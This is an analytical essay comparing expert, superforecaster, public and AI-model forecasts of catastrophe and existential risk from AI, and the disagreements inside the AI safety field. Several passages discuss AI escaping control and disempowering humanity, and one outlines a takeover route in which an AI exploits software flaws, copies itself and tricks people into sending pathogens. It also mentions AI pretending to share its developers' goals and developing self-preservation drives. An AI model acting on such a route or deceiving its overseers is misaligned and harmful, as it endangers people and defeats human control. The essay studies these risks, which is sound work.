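| AI goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 5% |
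| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall forecast for all six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Their probabilities for the first four premises multiply to about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 14%. Most of the disagreement comes from the fifth premise, disempowerment. Carlsmith's probability that such a disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control was eight times theirs.

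The sixth premise contributes a further factor of 2.4, but Carlsmith considers it largely a question of ethics. Two people could expect the same future and disagree about whether permanent rule by AI counts as an existential catastrophe. Without that premise, the multiplied estimates are 5.4% and 0.5%, still a tenfold difference.

Multiplying the medians exaggerates the disagreement, however. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall forecast was 1%. A product of medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products, and some forecasters may have been reluctant to accept the tiny number their own answers implied.

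In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI did arrive by then, it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These forecasts are consistent with the collaboration, where the skeptics expected much of the danger to come after 2100.

The exercise compares a group with one person, using that person's own list of steps, so it can't show that all concerned experts disagree with superforecasters at the same step. Carlsmith's reaction was much like that of the concerned group in 2023. Carlsmith did not find the written reviews very persuasive, and had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers. But Carlsmith accepted that anyone who would have become more worried after high estimates from the superforecasters must become at least slightly less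 worried after low ones.

### A larger and broader panel of experts

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives a better idea of what experts in general think. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks answered the second round, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

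The Forecasting Research Institute can also repeat a question to see whether opinion has changed. In the eighth round, it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The ninth round, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The tournament used nearly the same threshold, so these forecasts are much easier to compare with its 2022 forecasts than the collaboration's forecasts of existential catastrophe are. The table gives the median forecast of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe.

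| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's experts were less than half as worried about AI this century as the tournament's AI specialists had been. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, half the 2022 experts' figure and close to the superforecasters' 9%.

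The two samples are very different, so this doesn't show that experts became less worried. Most of the tournament's experts had volunteered for months of work on existential risk, and many had links with effective altruism. More than half of the experts in LEAP's second round were economists or think-tank researchers. The tournament probably drew unusually worried experts and so made the gap between experts and superforecasters look larger than it would with a broader panel. But LEAP's members are also a selected group, and economists may know less than AI researchers about how an AI system could escape control.

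The 2022 and 2026 forecasts for 2030 are nearly the same, but the 2026 forecasts cover only about four and a half years, compared with more than eight for the earlier ones. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, the 2026 estimate implies about one and a half times as much risk per year. So the lower figures for 2050 and 2100 do not mean that LEAP's experts saw less danger in the next few years.

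FRI's summary of the ninth round gives only the experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still give lower ones. It does give both groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters put the probability at 70%, slightly above the experts' 62%. Members of the public put it at 35%. The experts and superforecasters also agreed that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035.

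These answers make it hard to argue that superforecasters give low estimates because they think AI is harmless. They fit the result on Carlsmith's premises, where the superforecasters also expected serious failures but doubted that these would grow. But the agreement has limited value because most forecasters were thinking of cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. A faulty control system that killed 50 people would be little evidence about whether AI could take over.

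### How much the speed of progress matters

LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. That ratio is almost as large as the 5.6-fold gap between AI specialists and superforecasters in 2022. The median expert's answers implied that AI accounted for about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress.

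This may not conflict with the collaboration, where evidence about AI's abilities would hardly have changed the skeptics' minds, because the rapid scenario goes much further than the collaboration's questions about programming or mathematics. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while in the slow scenario it is a capable assistant. A skeptic unmoved by a new mathematical proof might still react to a machine that could do everything people can.

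Some of the forecasters' written reasons had also come up in the earlier debate. Optimists and pessimists both thought rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. James had made a similar argument using the comparison to an immune system.

Combining the two scenarios by weighting each by its probability can easily go wrong, because LEAP's forecasts about them can be mistaken for those probabilities. FRI asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been closest to the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. LEAP's first report presented such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, until commenters on *Introducing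 LEAP* objected and FRI changed the wording.

### Biological risk, where the groups are closer

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked about a disaster of intermediate size, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of such an epidemic and how the abilities of large language models (LLMs) would change it. According to the institute's memo of the same title, the forecasts were for the single year 2028.

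The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without the new abilities and 1.5% with them. One of those abilities was matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Experts and superforecasters have tended to agree fairly well on this subject, but not on extinction from AI.

Several features of the question may explain that. The year 2028 was close, epidemics have happened before, and the forecasters only had to imagine people using AI to do harm, not an AI with goals of its own. The disaster was also far smaller than the tournament's catastrophes. At today's population, killing 10% of humanity would take about 8,000 times as many deaths. If the groups agree about epidemics of this size, their disagreement about AI can't come simply from experts being alarmist about their own subject. But the fivefold increase, like the 2022 forecasts, is a matter of opinion,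 and it concerns a hypothetical situation.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 FRI added AI models as forecasters. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) collects weekly forecasts of catastrophic risk from four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and produces probabilities with a short explanation. FRI publishes the median of the four forecasts.

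The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the results for 10 September, with LEAP's expert medians for comparison. Catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Catastrophe | AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
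| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts are two to three times the experts' for 2050 and 2100. They are close to the tournament experts' 2022 forecasts, which gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 20% chance of one from any cause. The match may be a coincidence, but it is weak support for those experts. The models learned from human writing and search the web before they answer, so they may have drawn on the experts' published forecasts.

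FRI takes the models seriously mainly because the best AI systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters on ordinary questions, whose outcomes researchers could check. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why that record might not carry over to existential risk. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no comparable group of past events for existential risk from AI. This objection applies to people as much as to models, so it casts doubt on the whole table and doesn't favor the right-hand column.

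Other doubts are specific to AI models. Alexander reports that general-purpose models, the kind FRI uses, were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Another of AIRO's results depends on such a question: the models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rise by a factor of 1.42 if AI abilities improve faster than forecast over six months. AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, which could make their estimates of risk too low.

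The four models' forecasts also differ from each other, ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) for an AI catastrophe by 2050. FRI chooses the models by their scores on an index of AI ability, so new models will replace old ones, and the published risk could rise or fall only because the models changed. Using a small group of strong models is still sensible. In the Metaculus contest that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professional forecasters by about 12 points per question, while the ten best systems nearly matched them.

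### What people argue about in public

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in existing conversations, whereas FRI had to recruit participants and pay them to debate. It used AI models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose long interviews often concern AI. A version revised in September 2026 covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

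Two models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. In the contradictory pairs, the models searched for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

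| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides disagreed about causes and forecasts more often than expected given how much they discussed them, and about facts and values less often. Values and definitions seemed to matter more when the topic was human relationships with AI, but the sample was too small to be sure.

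One example pairs Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a disaster. The skeptics and the concerned group argued about the same things in 2023. Among all the guests, pessimists commonly argued that a misaligned superintelligence would have no place for humans and that technology was outpacing oversight. Optimists often replied that there was no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI would lack the drives that animals evolved.

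Koçak and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mainly about how the world works and not about morality, which they think the collaboration also showed. That seems right for existential risk, but the percentages depend on labels that are open to argument. For example, the models classed as factual a disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy over whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to disasters that allow no second chance. Both men could agree on every detail of that history and still disagree about what it implies for AI. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they were checking the extraction, not the classification of disagreements.

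The guests also gave few of the precise probabilities that made FRI's studies useful. Without them, two people with "optimistic" conclusions might put the risk at 2% and at one in a million. Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to narrow disagreements about forecasts, but the collaboration suggests this could take a long time. Even the answer to its best question for 2030 would close only about a twentieth of a typical gap in forecasts.

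*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread through society gradually, as electricity did. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint text with the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which they had criticized, about what the two sides agreed on. Both accepted that AI was a normal technology so far, that AI able to do everything people can would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that alignment was unsolved. They still disagreed about how soon such AI would come. This resembles LEAP's finding about the speed of progress, but the text gives no probabilities, and a few writers looking for common ground are not a representative sample of either side.

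### An hour of persuasion at Harvard

The tournament and the collaboration both suggest that argument changes few minds about AI risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) found larger shifts in views after an event of about an hour, held at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the alignment researchers named in the collaboration's cruxes, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

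About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose by 6 percentage points, to 57%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 chose the same range both times.

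Prior knowledge made a large difference. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject became more worried, and none became less worried. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried. The expert group is tiny, but its lack of movement fits FRI's results. Arguments may affect people most when they first hear them, and the collaboration's skeptics had already spent months in the tournament.

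The study had no control group, Soares was both the speaker and an author, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was around 50%, while AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave a median of 5% on a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies.

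The survey would also have missed the kind of change FRI was looking for, because its lowest answer, "under 5%", covers every skeptic in the collaboration. If a skeptic's estimate had risen from 0.12% to 4%, more than a 30-fold increase, Kestin and Soares would have counted that person as unchanged.

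## Disagreements missing from the safety field's own debates

People in the AI safety field argue with one another a lot, often in public, but the skeptics in FRI's collaboration sometimes disagreed with the concerned group about other things. If people in the field rarely hear certain objections, they could be overconfident without noticing. One way to check is to compare what they dispute among themselves with what outsiders dispute.

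### What surveys of the field show

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential security and agreed to publish their answers. In February 2026, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. This question was broader than the one FRI asked in 2023, because it included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033, and 27% thought it would probably arrive after 2035.

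A commenter on the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. People who worry about the harm AI does today, but don't expect AGI soon, often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend an AI safety summit.

An earlier survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, had a similar limitation. It went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at five other organisations who researched long-term AI topics. Anyone who had looked into such topics and decided they weren't worth researching probably didn't receive it. One reader of the results suspected that people with lower estimates are more willing to publish them under their own names.

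Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
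|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks of AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
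| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so the group apparently had only seven people. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also held. With seven people, an average of 1.29 means nobody agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 1.57 means at most one person thought the risks were overstated. Up to three could have agreed that future AIs will be tools, so opinions about AI's goals may have been more varied.

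The safety researchers were fairly close to the other experts on whether AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, but differed much more on whether people could deal with an AI that did. Seven people are too few to represent a field, but the collaboration's skeptics were also more confident than the concerned group that people could respond.

Field suspects that many experts are skeptical because they don't know the safety literature. Only 21% said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence. People who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and it may exist partly because worried people read more about the subject. Ignorance is an even weaker explanation for FRI's skeptics, several of whom discussed instrumental convergence in detail and still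 disagreed.

### What people in the field argue about

One long-running dispute is about whether AI built with today's methods can be made safe. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argues that any superintelligence built this way would be uncontrollable and cause human extinction. Wesley, in FRI's concerned group, was much less certain. In a call that Rosenberg and colleagues transcribed, Wesley traced about 95% of the danger to two unsolved problems: supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check, and making sure AI isn't just pretending to share its developers' goals. Wesley expected things to be fine if researchers solved both, and still gave people about an even chance if they didn't, because people might get lucky.

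The field is also divided over whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden leap. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated this at length in 2021. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Stella, a member of the concerned group, said that if progress is gradual, an AI that turned against people would face many others almost as capable. Some of those would have an interest in stopping it, so catastrophe might be "avoided by default".

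A third dispute is about method. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whom Severin Field quotes, distinguishes an "engineering" approach to AI safety from a "philosophy" approach. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which of them will get worse. Philosophers think about extremely advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible with current systems.

Recent polls show disagreement about values too. *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports a split in 2026 over whether the field neglects the suffering of animals and other non-humans. Some of this was a misunderstanding, because people who said yes were often comparing the attention the issue gets with its moral importance, while people who said no were comparing that attention with what the general public thinks.

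These polls are a poor guide to how common each view is. A commenter on the report objected that nearly half of its panel worked on non-human welfare or the risk of astronomical suffering, a far larger share than in the field as a whole, and one of the organisers agreed. A follow-up poll, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, used a panel of 15 "alignment researchers" that included Scott Alexander. Its organisers said that many people they had talked to disagreed widely about where the alignment community stood. People who don't know what their colleagues think may also find it hard to notice which views are missing.

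The skeptics' favourite topics are not prominent in any of these disputes. They are also absent from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda that *Mind the Gap!* credits with turning the founders' worries into technical work. Its five problems are harmful side effects, AI that exploits flaws in its reward, supervision of AI on difficult tasks, safe experimentation, and reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations. All five are about how AI behaves, not how quickly businesses adopt it, who would survive an attack or what governments would do. But a technical agenda would naturally leave those topics out, and other people in the field work on policy.

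### The skeptics' positions beside the field's

The table compares opinion inside the field with the skeptics' position on five questions. Most of the evidence for the second column comes from FRI's 11 concerned participants, so views across the whole field probably vary more than the column shows.

| Question | Range inside the field | Skeptics' position | Does anyone inside defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
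| How slowly will AI transform the economy? | 15% to 75% chance of explosive growth by 2070 | 0.1% to 11.2% chance of explosive growth; AI may need centuries to become dominant | In part: some accept that adoption could be slow, but centuries appear only as an outside chance |
| How many steps lead to extinction? | From a chain of six premises to the view that survival needs many things to go right | Many unlikely steps, so the risk is very low | Carlsmith uses the method but gets 5% |
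| Could AI kill everyone? | From "while still below human level in many areas" to "only after years of explosive growth" | Extremely hard, because some people would survive | In part: some expect AI to take control but leave survivors |
| Will society respond well enough? | From leaving regulation out of the forecast to high hopes of political attention | Testing, laws and public alarm will probably contain the danger | Some expect strict rules, but not that rules will be enough |
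| How much weight should untested theory carry? | From the philosophy approach to the engineering approach | Little, until real systems show the danger | Yes, as a way of doing research, but not as a reason for very low estimates |

**Slow deployment.** The skeptics' point about adoption impressed some of their opponents. Zoe, in the concerned group, wrote that integrating AI into the economy is much harder than building impressive demonstrations, and that this integration had hardly begun. Someone close to the field has also argued against explosive growth. In June 2023, Matt Clancy, who worked on innovation policy at Open Philanthropy, took the more doubtful side in a debate with Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch in the magazine *Asterisk*. But doubting an economic boom this century is a much weaker claim than expecting humans to stay in charge until 2450, the skeptics' median date.

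The skeptics treated catastrophe as a chain of steps, and Carlsmith's report does too, so the method has some support inside the safety field. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed the report still disagreed about the risk, because they gave very different probabilities for the later steps.

The concerned participants held quite different views about how AI could kill everyone, though they had little occasion to argue about it with each other. Vincent thought an AI could do it while still worse than people at many things. It would need to be better than any human at finding flaws in software, able to copy itself, and able to obtain a biological weapon, perhaps by tricking people into sending it dangerous pathogens. Pascal expected a much longer process. The world economy would first grow by 15% a year, then, one to ten years later, by over 100% a year. AI would be able to cause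 an existential catastrophe one to ten years after that.

Governments would have years of obvious warning in Pascal's version but might have almost none in Vincent's. On that point Pascal was closer to the skeptics than to Vincent, though Pascal still thought an AI civilisation would eventually be able to find the remaining people.

**Society's response.** One concerned participant said their original forecast had not really included regulation, while another had started out expecting people to take the risk fairly seriously. At the end, FRI asked everyone for their main disagreement with the other group. Some skeptics mentioned how people would react to AI, but none of the concerned participants mentioned government policy.

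The concerned group did expect some government action, and it thought US testing rules were far more likely than the skeptics did. The two sides disagreed about whether such measures would work, a question the concerned group had apparently spent less time on than alignment by 2023.

**Untested theory.** Blake, a skeptic, objected that the arguments for AI risk are untested, and found support in a research paper that participants had shared. Its author wrote that researchers in most subjects can test their arguments by observation or mathematics, but that neither was available for AI risk. So people who write about the danger have acknowledged the problem. Blake thought the lack of tests should keep the risk estimate low, while many concerned participants thought it was a reason not to be confident in either direction.

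### How much the gap in the forecasts proves

FRI chose its participants for their views on risk, so it means little that the two groups' first estimates of existential catastrophe didn't overlap (at most 3% in one group and at least 4% in the other).

FRI did not choose anyone for their views on economic growth, but the two groups' growth forecasts didn't overlap either. The highest probability any skeptic gave to explosive growth (over 15% in a single year) before 2070 was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%. If views on growth had nothing to do with views on risk, the chance that the 11 concerned participants would have the 11 highest forecasts out of 22 would be 1 in 705,432.

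Opinions about growth and risk must therefore be related, which makes the gap less informative about the field. If people who expect explosive growth are usually more worried about AI, then FRI also sorted people by their growth forecasts when it sorted them by risk. A safety researcher who put the chance of explosive growth at 5% might well have given a lower estimate of the risk too, making them less likely to join the concerned group. The gap was also only 3.8 percentage points, and a single recruit could have closed it.

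The typical forecasts are better evidence than the edges of the ranges. The concerned group's average for explosive growth was 41.6% and the skeptics' was 2.7%. A few unusual recruits could not have removed a difference that large. The difference suggests that people as worried as the concerned group rarely share the skeptics' view of growth, but not that the field has no such people.

### Arguments that nobody present believes

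The collaboration found that arguments were missing from the safety field's debates more often because people knew them but didn't believe them, and so didn't develop them, than because people hadn't heard them. FRI's final survey showed that the concerned group could list most of the skeptics' arguments.

McCluskey went into the 2022 tournament unprepared for smart people who thought AI was mostly hype. He blamed this on the time he had spent on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Events since then have favoured his view of AI progress, but his isolation from people who disagreed made him less persuasive and could have stopped him from noticing a mistake.

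Something similar seems to have happened with the participant who had left out regulation. They surely knew that governments could pass laws about AI, but people can leave even a familiar consideration out of a forecast if nobody asks about it.

People can also know that others disagree with them but be wrong about why. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Rodriguez said that people who weren't worried about AI often seemed to believe that safety work would succeed or that governments would prevent misuse. She was surprised that the skeptics mainly expected the danger to come later. Her earlier impression was partly right, since one of the skeptics' best arguments was that people would probably solve alignment. But someone who had prepared to argue only about alignment would have missed the disagreement about timing.

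Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, thought there was about a one in ten chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2195. A commenter on the 2026 survey mentioned this to show that the field's views on timing were more varied than the survey suggested. But the estimate describes one person's uncertainty. Kokotajlo takes a very late date seriously but has no reason to build the best case for it, whereas someone who expected a late date would.

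The most direct complaint came from Blake, who said the concerned group spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity" and made up disaster scenarios there from theories that would probably have little to do with reality. Blake also thought the group found catastrophes much easier to imagine than harmless futures, and that this raised their estimates.

The long-term survey only partly supports this. The concerned group could imagine AI going well, since it thought very good futures more likely than the skeptics did. But it gave much less weight than the skeptics did to futures in between, such as one where powerful AI exists but few people use it. The median skeptic was also more worried than at least three-quarters of the concerned group about one bad outcome, a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI. If the field overlooks some futures, they may be those that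 are disappointing or unpleasant but not final.

Some of the people who study those futures work in AI ethics, which *Mind the Gap!* describes as divided from AI safety. The two fields share many terms, including "alignment", but have different motives and interests. In Severin Field's survey, one expert wrote that the real danger was not rogue AI but slow damage to society, such as fake news and rising inequality. FRI's skeptics mostly came from forecasting, so the collaboration could not show what the safety field would learn from people in AI ethics.

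### The case that the field is open enough

The field's defenders can point out that its members disagree widely about the size of the risk. The concerned group's first estimates ran from 4% to 65%. In odds, which are better for comparing small probabilities with large ones, the highest estimate was about 45 times the lowest, and the lowest was about 42 times the median skeptic's 0.1%. By this measure, the least worried member was slightly closer to the median skeptic than to the group's most worried member.

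The wide range of estimates shows that the field doesn't have a single opinion, but it doesn't show that people in the field have considered every reason for doubt. Two people can arrive at 4% and 65% by disagreeing only about alignment, while making the same assumptions about how quickly AI will spread and what governments will do.

Another reply is that researchers had already answered many of the skeptics' points in print. Xander, for example, supported the case for explosive growth with a quantitative model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a society of digital minds. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that concerned readers may be disappointed by how few specific refutations the skeptics offered and how often they repeated that the long-term future is hard to predict. On this view, the skeptics gave more weight to an argument the field had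 already considered, and had no better ones to add.

That may be true of several of the five questions. But in a live debate, an opponent can reply where a written answer would have stopped. In the debate about AI research, for example, Kim replied to Xander that Google could afford to hire more AI researchers and chose not to. This doesn't settle how much cheap AI researchers would speed up AI research, but anyone who makes Xander's argument again has to explain this evidence.

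The same doubts apply to the skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters who had discussed the risks with each other in 2022 before they met any experts. Three skeptics separately said their main disagreement with the concerned group was that they thought extinction would require a long chain of events. They may have reached this view independently, or it may have come from shared habits that make people good at forecasting elections. The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress also look like a shared mistake.

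Someone who studies AI and concludes that the existential risk is about one in a thousand will often move on to another subject, whether or not they are right. The people who remain will then agree with each other more than the evidence justifies. Their agreement should therefore count for less, but that doesn't show whether 20% is too high.

People in the safety field disagree about the size of the risk and know most of the objections to their views. The evidence supports a fairly narrow criticism of the field, that it seems to have few people who would argue that AI will spread very slowly or that society will cope. Their absence matters less to the question of whether killing everyone is feasible, since Vincent and Pascal already disagreed about it, and to the use of theory, which people in the field already dispute.

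### What the collaboration revealed inside the concerned group

Arguing with outsiders can also reveal disagreements between people on the same side. Both groups were divided over whether explosive growth would be good or bad news. It would make six of the 11 concerned participants less worried and five more worried. Among the skeptics, five would become more worried, two would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates.

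The concerned group agreed far more about alignment. Every member who answered would become less worried if researchers found a theoretical solution, or if the well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people often debate whether AI will cause explosive growth, and suggest spending more of that effort on how such growth would affect the risk.

Xander explained that such growth could be reassuring because it would almost certainly mean that superintelligent AI had existed for a year without killing everyone. Someone who expected a catastrophe soon after superintelligence arrived would conclude that the most dangerous moment had passed, while someone who expected AI to gain control slowly would learn only that the dangerous technology now existed.

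Two people can agree about the overall risk and still react in opposite ways. In an invented example, both think there is a 50% chance of superintelligence this century, and that explosive growth will follow if humanity survives the first year after it arrives, but they disagree about when the danger comes.

| | Expects early danger | Expects late danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in the first year of superintelligence | 50% | 5% |
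| Chance of catastrophe later, if humanity survives that year | 10% | 50% |
| Overall risk today | 27.5% | 26.3% |
| Risk after a year of explosive growth | 10% | 50% |

These two people would appear to agree in a survey that covered only the overall risk, but they would want quite different policies. The person who expects early danger would put almost all their effort into preparing before superintelligence arrives. The other would also care about how governments and companies behave during the boom, so they would have good reason to study the skeptics' case that society can respond in time.
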